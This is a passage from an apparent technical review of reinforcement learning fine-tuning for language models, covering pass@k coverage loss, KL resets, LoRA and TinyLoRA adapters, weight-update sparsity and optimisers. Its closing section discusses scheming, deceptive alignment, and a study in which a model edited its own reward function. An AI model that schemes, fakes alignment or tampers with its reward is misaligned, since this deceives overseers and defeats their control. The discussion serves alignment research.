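| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16 points. On new problems, single-attempt accuracy rose by 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Much of the loss in pass@256 therefore came while the model was improving mainly on problems it had already seen.

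A model can reach the correct final answer to a maths problem by a lucky guess, especially over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 school maths problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound derivation. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

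### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that current training makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2024 maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

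They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. On two competition problems, these solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. Amplification would produce this result, though two problems are a small sample. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

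Longer training has given different results on puzzles. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares base models with versions trained using ProRL, a prolonged training method that periodically resets the policy used in its KL penalty. In the puzzles below, the model must colour the points of a graph so that connected points have different colours.

| Puzzle | Attempts | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
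| Graph colouring | 1 | 14% | 100% |
| Graph colouring | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| Harder version | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Harder version | 1,024 | 98% | 100% |
| Version with 20 points | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| Version with 20 points | 2 | 0% | 98% |

In the first two versions, the base model could already solve nearly everything with enough attempts, so training made it far more reliable without reducing its coverage. In the version with 20 points, training looks more like it added a new ability, but two attempts are too few to show that the base model could never solve it. *The Invisible Leash* also reports tasks on which the trained model covers less than its base, so prolonged training does not reliably prevent a loss of coverage.

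The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has the ability in a formal sense, but nobody could use it without a way to check all those attempts. Policy gradient training can strengthen only outputs that the model samples, so some early success is necessary. But training can build on intermediate successes, so a solution that is practically unreachable at the start may be common several thousand updates later.

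### Why a model can stop solving a problem

Softmax amplification does not explain the loss in pass@k. Suppose each problem has its own parameters and training follows exact gradients in small steps. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and all others 0, the expected reward on a problem is the probability of solving it, which gradient ascent never lowers. One correct solution may displace another, but the total probability of correct solutions does not fall, so pass@k does not fall either, for any k.

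The losses must therefore come from something this idealised setting leaves out, most likely shared parameters. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, only about 3% of groups of eight outputs will contain a success. In the other 97%, all eight outputs earn zero, so GRPO makes no update for that problem. Any change in its success rate in the meantime comes from updates for other problems, which may make a habit that works on easier problems more common on all problems.

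Pass@k treats all correct solutions alike, so it doesn't measure whether training favours one correct solution over another. A model could lose every method but one for each problem and still have a perfect score. To test the softmax proofs, researchers would have to sort correct outputs into distinct methods and track each method's share during training, starting from a known mix.

Another possible explanation for the losses is low entropy, since a model that nearly always writes the same thing gains little from extra attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This slightly improved the trained model's results with many attempts, but the base model still did better. Loss of entropy therefore accounts for only part of the difference. However, raising the temperature flattens all next-token probabilities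 by the same rule, so it may not restore the particular solutions that training made rare.

### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study another way good outputs can disappear. They define response coverage as the average over prompts of 1/π*, where π* is the total probability of the best responses to a prompt. 1/π* is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower coverage values are better.

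A policy can lose entropy without losing coverage. In the example with starting policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and two tied best answers, plain softmax training removes all the entropy, while coverage improves from 1.25 to 1. Coverage collapses when the policy shifts probability away from every best answer.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the starting policy is good. Their theorem covers a single prompt with exact gradients, and each response has its own logit. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, there are rewards and a starting policy with coverage of at most 6 such that, before plain policy gradient settles within ε of the maximum reward, its coverage value reaches

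exp(Θ(1/√ε))

where Θ hides constant factors. The number of steps needed is at least proportional to this value divided by the step size and √ε. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, the coverage value would be about 3,000 for ε = 1/64 and 9 million for ε = 1/256. Yet 26 samples from the same starting policy would include a best response more than 99% of the time.

The collapse occurs while expected reward keeps rising, as in the earlier example where a common action worth 0.9 crowded out a rare one worth 1. The best action started with a probability of 1% in that example, but the theorem shows that the problem can occur even when it starts at one sixth.

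A KL penalty against the starting model does not help, because it must be weak to allow a policy within ε of the maximum, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after coverage has become very poor. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and periodically reset its reference to the current policy. If training solves each penalised problem exactly, every round is equivalent to one natural gradient step. With starting coverage of 6, a penalty strength of 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after 249 rounds, provided training solves each problem accurately enough.

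The natural gradient keeps tied responses at their starting ratio, so resets could preserve variety among equally good answers as well as access to the best ones. But each round starts with the policy equal to the reference, where the gradient of the penalty is zero, so the first step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Huang and colleagues note that common practice takes only one to four gradient steps on each batch. If the reference were reset with every batch, the penalty would have little effect and amplification would continue much as before.

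### Whether the theory predicts the measurements

The collapse theorem does not predict the losses that Yue and colleagues measured in maths. They rewarded only correctness. When rewards are 0 or 1 and parameters are separate, expected reward equals the probability of a best response, so it cannot rise while coverage collapses. The theorem applies more naturally to graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes, where a partly correct answer can take probability from a fully correct one.

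The theory's treatment of KL penalties has some support. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to their GRPO training, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This agrees with the claim that a weak, fixed penalty does not protect coverage, but the theory does not explain why the penalty would reduce it. The result is also weak evidence about ties, because an exact solution with this penalty would preserve the ratios between correct answers without necessarily helping the model solve more problems.

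ProRL combined resets with prolonged training and kept or extended coverage on the graph puzzles. Huang and colleagues cite the ProRL developers' observation that a penalty tied to a fixed reference can come to dominate training and slow it. Resets are therefore a plausible cause of the better results, but ProRL also differed from Yue and colleagues' runs in its tasks, starting model and length of training. The guarantees for complete algorithms apply to policies with fixed features in which each response is a single action, not to a language model whose features change during training.

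### Objectives that weight problems differently

Some proposals from 2026 change the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success probability p, whereas maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, maximises the average of ln p. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so under maximum likelihood a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight it has in the ordinary objective.

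The two objectives are related by a series:

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the k = 1 term, so it optimises the result of one attempt. The proposed method, MaxRL, keeps more terms as it takes more samples per problem. In its simplest form, it adds up the gradients of the successful outputs and divides by the number of successes, whereas REINFORCE divides by the total number of samples. Taking more samples therefore changes MaxRL's objective as well as reducing noise.

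Dividing by p also cancels the factor that makes plain softmax updates small when successes are rare. The paper reports that MaxRL matched or beat GRPO and RLOO in every setting tested, and was up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO when the model made many attempts and a perfect checker picked out the correct ones.

Another approach scores a policy by the best of several draws. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a mixed policy optimal when rewards are uncertain. Suppose there is a 75% chance that only action A is good and a 25% chance that only action B is good. With one draw, the best policy always chooses A and succeeds 75% of the time. With two draws, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.75 on each draw and succeeds 81% of the time.

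When rewards are known and fixed, as in most maths training, this advantage of mixing disappears. For m draws the objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is still highest when every draw is correct. The objective only reduces the weight on problems the model already solves reliably. Nishimori and colleagues tested their method on small video games, not on language models. It kept entropy higher than PPO with an entropy bonus and scored better on one of the two benchmarks.

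### What reweighting does to tied answers

When rewards are 0 or 1, each of these objectives multiplies the ordinary gradient for a problem by a positive number that depends only on p. If each problem has its own parameters, the policy therefore follows the same path under every objective, and only its speed differs. The path from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) still leads to (1, 0, 0).

The speed can matter in a finite run. The table shows the second answer's share at t = 100 for each weight in this example. For GRPO, the weight comes from dividing rewards by their standard deviation, and the calculation averages over all possible groups.

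| Objective | Weight | Second answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two draws | 2(1 − p) | 28% |
| Ordinary expected reward | 1 | 18% |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 18% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | About 2.1 to 2.6 | 13% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4% |

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates large after the model has nearly mastered a problem. Little reward is left to gain at that stage, and further training mainly widens the lead of the more likely answer. Scoring the best of two draws has the opposite effect. Maximum likelihood helps with hard problems but leaves the competition between correct answers almost unchanged, so an objective that preserves coverage of problems does not necessarily preserve variety among the correct answers to each one.

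In a real model, the weights also determine which problems most influence the shared parameters. The closest test of group normalisation is Yue and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. On new maths problems, RLOO had a pass@1 of 28.1% and a pass@256 of 69.2%, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for GRPO. The difference in pass@256 is about seven problems out of 821, which is too small to be conclusive. RLOO also matched the base model's pass@256 of 69.1%, so not every method reduced pass@256 at that stage of training. Their longer run used only GRPO.

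### Clipping and the number of samples

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of outputs. Clipping removes the incentive to make a good output more likely once its probability has risen by a set fraction since sampling, often 20%. It has no effect on the first update, because no probability has changed yet. With a 20% limit, the incentive to raise a token (a word or part of a word) that started at 1% ends when it reaches 1.2%. A token that started at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the limit never affects it. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that were already likely, and some methods set a higher upper limit to reduce this effect.

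In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, clipping limits the noise from outputs whose probability has changed greatly since sampling, while the KL penalty makes the optimisation easier. They apply clipping to whole responses, whereas PPO for language models usually applies it to each token. The difference is large, because if each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

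None of the comparisons in these studies changes only the clipping and measures the variety of outputs. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, had a pass@256 of 67.0% on Yue and colleagues' new problems, slightly below GRPO. But DAPO also discards problems on which all sampled outputs succeed or all fail, so this result does not isolate the effect of the higher limit.

More samples per problem may protect coverage. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, although the base model still did better in the end. The larger groups would give rare correct solutions more chances to appear, but the run stopped after 220 steps, before it had converged. Some of the coverage may therefore have survived because the model trained for less time.

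## Comparisons of full training with small adapters

The most direct way to test the effect of parameterisation in a large model is to change only which weights are trained, keeping the starting model, data and reward the same. To save memory, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Several groups have compared adapters with full training under reinforcement learning, almost always by scores on maths problems.

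### How a LoRA adapter changes a layer

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind of adapter, freezes such a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million weights. In a rank-1 adapter, B is one column of 4,096 numbers and A is one row of 4,096, so training adjusts 8,192 weights. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable weights. B starts at zero, so adding the adapter leaves the starting policy unchanged.

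The rank limits which changes are possible. A rank-1 adapter computes a single weighted sum of the layer's inputs and adds that multiple of a single pattern to the outputs. The adapter also affects how fast W moves in the directions that remain. If G is the gradient of expected reward with respect to W, full training moves W along G, while small gradient steps on A and B move it along

γ²(G AᵀA + BBᵀ G)

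The factors AᵀA and BBᵀ play the same role as JJᵀ did for a single decision. Suppose a layer has two inputs, γ is 1, A is (0.6, 0.8), and training uses only the input (1, 0). Full training never changes the layer's response to (0, 1). The adapter's first step changes that response by 0.48 for every 0.36 it changes the response to (1, 0), so it affects the untrained input more than the trained one.

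In practice, A is initialised randomly. The average of AᵀA over initialisations is proportional to the identity matrix, so the average first step points in the same direction as the first step of full training. A higher rank brings the first step of a single run closer to this average.

### Equal scores at rank 1

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares full training with adapters of different ranks, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The reinforcement learning runs used a basic policy gradient method with a group-average baseline. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set. Even rank-1 adapters matched the best performance of full training, to within the noise in the results. The article presents these scores only in plots.

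Small adapters also matched full training on problems that were not in the training data, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a school maths competition. Both kinds of training led to longer reasoning with backtracking and self-checking. These are signs of similar behaviour, but only on maths.

Thinking Machines explains the result by counting information. Each output receives one reward, which provides about one bit. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 outputs for each therefore provides about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 adapters on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million parameters. The adapters have more than enough capacity to store this information. But when several behaviours receive the same reward, this count does not show which of them training will favour.

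The choice of layers mattered more than the rank. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Thinking Machines explains this by the gradient overlaps that spread an update from one output to others. For small amounts of fine-tuning, adapters on every layer give roughly the same overlaps as full training. If the overlaps stayed similar throughout a run, the two methods would also have similar side effects on prompts outside the training set.

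The product form BA can still affect performance. In some supervised runs, adapters lost more performance than full training did when the batch size increased. Raising the rank did not help, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain the gap.

### Training with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The directions of the strongest pieces are called principal directions. TinyLoRA changes a matrix only by recombining its strongest pieces:

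W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest pieces (two in the main experiments). Each P is a fixed random matrix, so training adjusts only the numbers v, which many layers can share.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K with only 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes. How much it improved is unclear, because the paper gives its score before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The next table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks after GRPO training on harder problems.

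| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | Not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full training for the first model but only 29% for the second. Morris and colleagues took the scores for full training from an earlier paper with similar settings, so small differences between the last rows mean little.

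The model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Models with larger adapters tended to earn more reward during training and write longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. With supervised training, 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score only to 83%.

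Very small adapters could also determine which tied behaviour wins. In the earlier example with rewards (1, 1, 0) and a starting policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), suppose that training adjusts a single number v, which moves the three logits in fixed proportions:

| Change in logits per unit of v | Final policy |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, −2) | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| (2, 1, −3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 2, −3) | (0, 1, 0) |

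All three policies earn the maximum reward, and in the last case the action that started out less likely ends up with all the probability. In TinyLoRA, the random matrices help set these proportions before training begins. In a real model the proportions also vary between prompts and as v grows, so the effect may be much weaker. It would take little compute to look for the effect by comparing adapters that differ only in their random matrices.

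*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to get tighter guarantees about average reward on new problems like those in training. The guarantees are tighter because a policy that differs from a known model by a few numbers has a very short description. Such guarantees do not distinguish between policies with equal reward.

### Differences that scores can miss

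Neither Thinking Machines nor Morris and colleagues report tests of forgetting, variety among correct answers, or safety. *SRPO* (2026), whose training method also includes distillation, compares adapters with full training only on accuracy and memory use. Its rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difference of less than one of the exam's 30 problems.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, measured how far the policy moved in short GRPO runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Higher-rank adapters moved further from the starting policy, and adapters trained without a KL penalty kept their accuracy. This suggests that a low rank can partly substitute for a KL penalty, although Rottman and colleagues call the results exploratory. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues,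 models that stayed closer to the starting model forgot less, so low-rank adapters might also reduce forgetting, but that would need a separate test.

There is more evidence on forgetting from fine-tuning in general. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but adds strong new directions, called "intruder dimensions", to the weight matrices, which full fine-tuning does not. Shrinking these directions after training restored much of the model's fit to its pretraining data, with little loss on the new task. Two models with similar task scores can therefore have different internal changes, with effects that the scores do not measure. These results do not establish whether reinforcement learning with adapters also produces intruder dimensions.

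Geodesic's proposed experiment with a planted harmless habit would test for implicit bias more directly if researchers ran it with both full training and adapters of several ranks.

### The weights that full training changes

Full training can change every weight, but reinforcement learning often leaves most of them nearly unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% changed that little.

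Full training changed the weights in nearly all layers, and the matrices of changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Full training therefore does not naturally produce the low-rank changes that a rank-1 adapter is limited to, so if both methods earn the same reward, they do so by changing the weights in very different ways.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed before. In the run that used PRIME, a policy gradient method that also rewards intermediate steps, about 90% of the weights matched those from full training, and all matched to within 0.0001. Yet the restricted model scored 72.2% on 500 maths problems, compared with 69.8% for full training. The difference of 12 problems could easily be noise, but it means that nearly equal weights do not prove that two models behave identically.

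The main reported cause of weights staying unchanged is training on outputs close to what the model would already produce. Supervised training on a model's own correct outputs left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run changed the figure only from 69.8% to 68.8%. However, the number of unchanged weights also depends on how they are stored.

### Changes hidden by rounding

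Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so with a learning rate of 0.000003 the stored weight would change only after about 13 steps in the same direction.

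The paper finds that the gradients are dense, meaning that most weights receive a nonzero gradient. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same gap between gradients and visible weight changes in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under five reinforcement learning set-ups. Most weights appeared unchanged only after conversion from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16. Reinforcement learning tends to need small learning rates to remain stable, so rounding matters more than in supervised training.

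Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also object to a fixed threshold of 0.00001, because a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. With a threshold that scales with the weight, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised training. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but the share was often lower than in the earlier study. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

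The study responds to the precision objection by arguing that rounding alone does not explain which weights change. Its training software accumulates updates in 32-bit numbers, so small changes that consistently point the same way eventually become visible. The study also compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

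This overlap is evidence for a shared bias, but rounding could produce some of it. All five runs began with the same weights, and rounding is least likely to hide changes to small weights, so the same small weights would tend to appear in every run's list of changes.

### Updates away from the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that the shape of the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning away from the model's principal directions. Reinforcement learning rotated these directions only slightly and barely changed their strengths. Supervised training changed both much more, including in a comparison where the two methods had similar maths scores. The pattern also appeared in models trained to use tools or trained on human preferences.

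The theory behind this claim starts from the small change in policy at each step, which limits the size of the weight update. A standard theorem then gives

sin(angle of rotation) ≤ size of update / gap

where the gap is the difference in strength between the last principal piece and the next one. An update of size 0.1 with a gap of 1 can rotate the principal directions by at most about 6 degrees. But this holds for small updates in any direction. It shows that the principal directions stay nearly fixed, and does not prove that updates avoid them.

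Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights", the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of a weight matrix. Training changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict, and the result became stronger when the researchers excluded principal weights with small values. However, the remaining weights are the larger ones, where rounding hides changes most effectively, so rounding could still explain the result.

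In another test, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the model's matrices without changing its outputs, then trained it again. In the rotated layers, the overlap with the weights changed in the original run fell to chance, while in other layers it stayed high. This shows that which weights change depends on how the network represents its policy. But the rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so it affects rounding as well as the geometry they wanted to test. They did not compare how the resulting models behaved.

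They also trained with part of the network frozen. Progress was slowest when they trained only the most principal half of the weights. Training the other half, plus any weights with small values, closely tracked full training throughout and reached comparable accuracy with about 70% of the parameters. This is stronger evidence because it tests what the weights can contribute, though rounding may again have limited changes to the larger, principal weights.

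A comparison with PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the principal directions, supports the same conclusion. At ranks 8, 32 and 64, PiSSA gave no clear improvement over LoRA in 200 training steps, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early. But the two adapters differ in their starting sizes. LoRA's B is zero at first, so early changes to A have almost no effect, whereas in PiSSA changes to either matrix affect the model from the first step. The same learning rate can therefore change the model more with PiSSA, which could cause a collapse regardless of which directions the adapter starts from.

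TinyLoRA is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim, that reinforcement learning must avoid the principal directions to raise reward. It changes each matrix only within those directions, yet it achieved most of full training's improvement on one Qwen model. Full training with common settings may still be biased towards avoiding them.

### Adam and plain gradient descent

The optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with consistently small gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients. In the equation for a single decision, this scaling puts another matrix between J and Jᵀ, as the natural gradient does.

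Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with plain gradient descent and two methods that each keep one of Adam's features. RMSProp keeps the separate scaling of each weight but not the momentum. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B after GRPO training on maths. The score is the average over six benchmarks, with answers limited to 8,000 tokens. The effective rank is the share of directions needed to account for 99% of the squared size of the weight changes.

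| Optimiser | Average score | Weights changed | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 69.5 | 8.7% | 88% |
| RMSProp | 71.1 | 13.5% | 85% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 67.3 | 0.01% | 26% |
| Plain gradient descent | 70.0 | 0.01% | 26% |

The scores are similar, but the weight changes differ. Scaling each weight's update separately accounts for most of this difference, since momentum barely affects the last two columns. These figures use the fixed threshold that Zhu and colleagues criticised, so weights outside the 0.01% may still have been updated. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove.

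They also suggest why Adam has less of an advantage here than in supervised training. In reinforcement learning, typical gradient sizes varied much less between weights, so Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update had less to correct. Momentum was almost unrelated to the next gradient, with a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised training. Plain gradient descent needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW to do well.

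The choice of optimiser also affected performance on programming tasks. With answers of up to 4,000 tokens, Qwen3 1.7B solved 49.6% of problems on the MBPP benchmark in a single attempt after training with plain gradient descent, and 39.3% after AdamW. With ten attempts, it solved 65.2% and 64.4%. Across four benchmarks, the average advantage of plain gradient descent was 8.7 points with one attempt and 1.6 with ten. The two models could solve nearly the same share of problems, but the one trained with plain gradient descent did so more reliably. The experiment did not measure whether its successful answers used fewer methods, or what either model had forgotten.

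Plain gradient descent could also help settle the disagreement about rounding. In exact arithmetic, rotating the matrices as Zhu and colleagues did would not change the policy's path under plain gradient descent, because the updates rotate with the weights. Under Adam the path could change, because Adam scales each weight separately. Repeating the rotation test with both optimisers in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the effect comes from rounding and how much from Adam.

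## Arguments about the goals a trained agent ends up with

Two models can earn equal reward even though training changed their weights in very different ways. Many AI safety researchers worry that such models could also have different goals. An agent's goal, in the sense used here, is the outcome that best explains its choices across many situations, including ones that training did not cover. The argument from reward to goals has three steps:

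1. Several goals would lead an agent to earn high reward in training.
2. Which of them the agent acquires therefore depends on something other than reward, such as the starting policy or how easily the network can represent each goal.
3. The acquired goal determines what the agent does in new situations.

Several goals often fit the same reward, as seeking yellow things and seeking lines did in the maze experiments. The proofs on tied actions show that training can favour one of several equally rewarded actions, but they do not extend this result to goals. The claim that a goal then governs behaviour in new situations has the least support, because an agent can fail in a new situation without having an unintended goal. For example, a linear controller that fails from an untrained starting state never learned a response to that state.

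In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed a "behavioral selection model" in which training strengthens a motivation when the behaviour it causes earns reward. A wish for reward, a wish to do the task and an almost arbitrary long-term aim can therefore all be strengthened. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that identical training behaviour can lead to radically different results after deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might revise its motivations by reflecting on them.

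### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions before each press concerned rubbish, so the updates strengthen its tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up, not a tendency to seek the button.

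In reply to the objection that training selects for reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Knowing that training selects for reward is therefore not enough to tell which of these the robot will pursue.

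Convergence theorems do not settle the matter either. If pressing the button earned more reward than binning rubbish, training with exact softmax gradients would eventually make the robot favour pressing it, however unlikely that was at first. But if training relied on sampled actions, a robot with a one in a trillion chance of pressing the button would almost certainly never press it, so there would be nothing to reinforce.

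Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to the rewarded action. He withdrew this in November 2022 as untrue of policy gradients in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A LoRA adapter is a counterexample to the original claim. Its output starts at zero, so it contributes nothing to the first action, but the first update still changes it because the adapter could have made that action more likely. In the same way, training could strengthen a motive that played no part in a rewarded action.

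Turner's argument covers model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent does not plan with an explicit model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that searches for plans with high predicted reward is a clear case, and Turner accepts that such designs exist. The two positions conflict only if the agent has learned to plan this way without being designed to.

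Turner's essay also did not analyse pretrained language models. Their pretraining text includes material about reward and reinforcement learning. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought, because the models may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. The model then edited its own reward function in well under 1% of trials. This is too rare to suggest that reward had become its main goal, but it shows that gaming can spread to behaviour that training never rewarded.

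### Schemers and other models that fit training

A schemer behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) calls this deceptive alignment and describes two other kinds of model that behave identically in training. One has the intended goal built in. The other has a "pointer" to what its designers want, meaning it works out their wishes and then follows them. Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough to expose every simple mistake, so all three get perfect scores.

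Hubinger then considers two accounts of how training arrives at a solution. If path dependence is high, early events in a run determine which solution it reaches. One piece of evidence is that copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently. If path dependence is low, runs converge on much the same simple solution whatever happens early on. As evidence for this, he cites networks that learn an exact arithmetic rule after generalising poorly for a long time. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but thinks both accounts are plausible.

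Theorems on implicit bias show that gradient descent on separable data ends in the same direction from any start, but the action that plain softmax training selects among tied actions depends on the starting policy. Whether the starting point matters can therefore differ between the supervised and reinforcement learning stages of a single model's training.

In the high path dependence account, a model first picks up rough proxies, such as moving towards the right of the screen. It also learns about the world, including how its training works. Hubinger expects this knowledge to improve faster than the proxies, until the model understands the training objective better than its proxies capture it. Training can close this gap by giving the model a pointer to the objective, but every error in the pointer reduces the model's reward, and correcting them all takes many steps. A schemer doesn't need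 these corrections, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to work out what training rewards and do it.

This argument depends on the order in which abilities develop, which nobody has measured for models capable of scheming. It also assumes that training can turn a model with rough proxies into one with a long-term goal without lowering its reward along the way.

If path dependence is low, the comparison depends on simplicity and speed. A schemer's final goal can be very simple, whereas the intended goal may take a lot of information to specify. But a schemer has to reason about training before it acts, which uses computation that a model with the intended goal can use for the task. Hubinger expects simplicity to favour schemers and speed to favour aligned models. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives more weight to the extra reasoning than to the simpler goal.

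### Counting the goals that fit

Carlsmith's report also gives a counting argument for expecting scheming. In this argument, very many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme and so get high reward, while a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do as well. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among high-reward models, and without other information we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, with the weaker conclusion that scheming deserves substantial probability until there is some reason to think that training avoids it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form, in which the conclusion holds "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome.

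Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that fit all 992 training problems has about 430 million digits, and the share of them that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet trained networks add correctly.

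Networks can also generalise badly, so good generalisation is not inevitable. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to fail on new data. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%. Many were close in weight space to an ordinarily trained network with 98.5% test accuracy.

The softmax example is another reason not to treat all solutions as equally likely. Plain softmax training converges to (1, 0, 0) from any start that favours the first action, whereas a policy drawn uniformly from the example's optimal policies would almost never be exactly (1, 0, 0).

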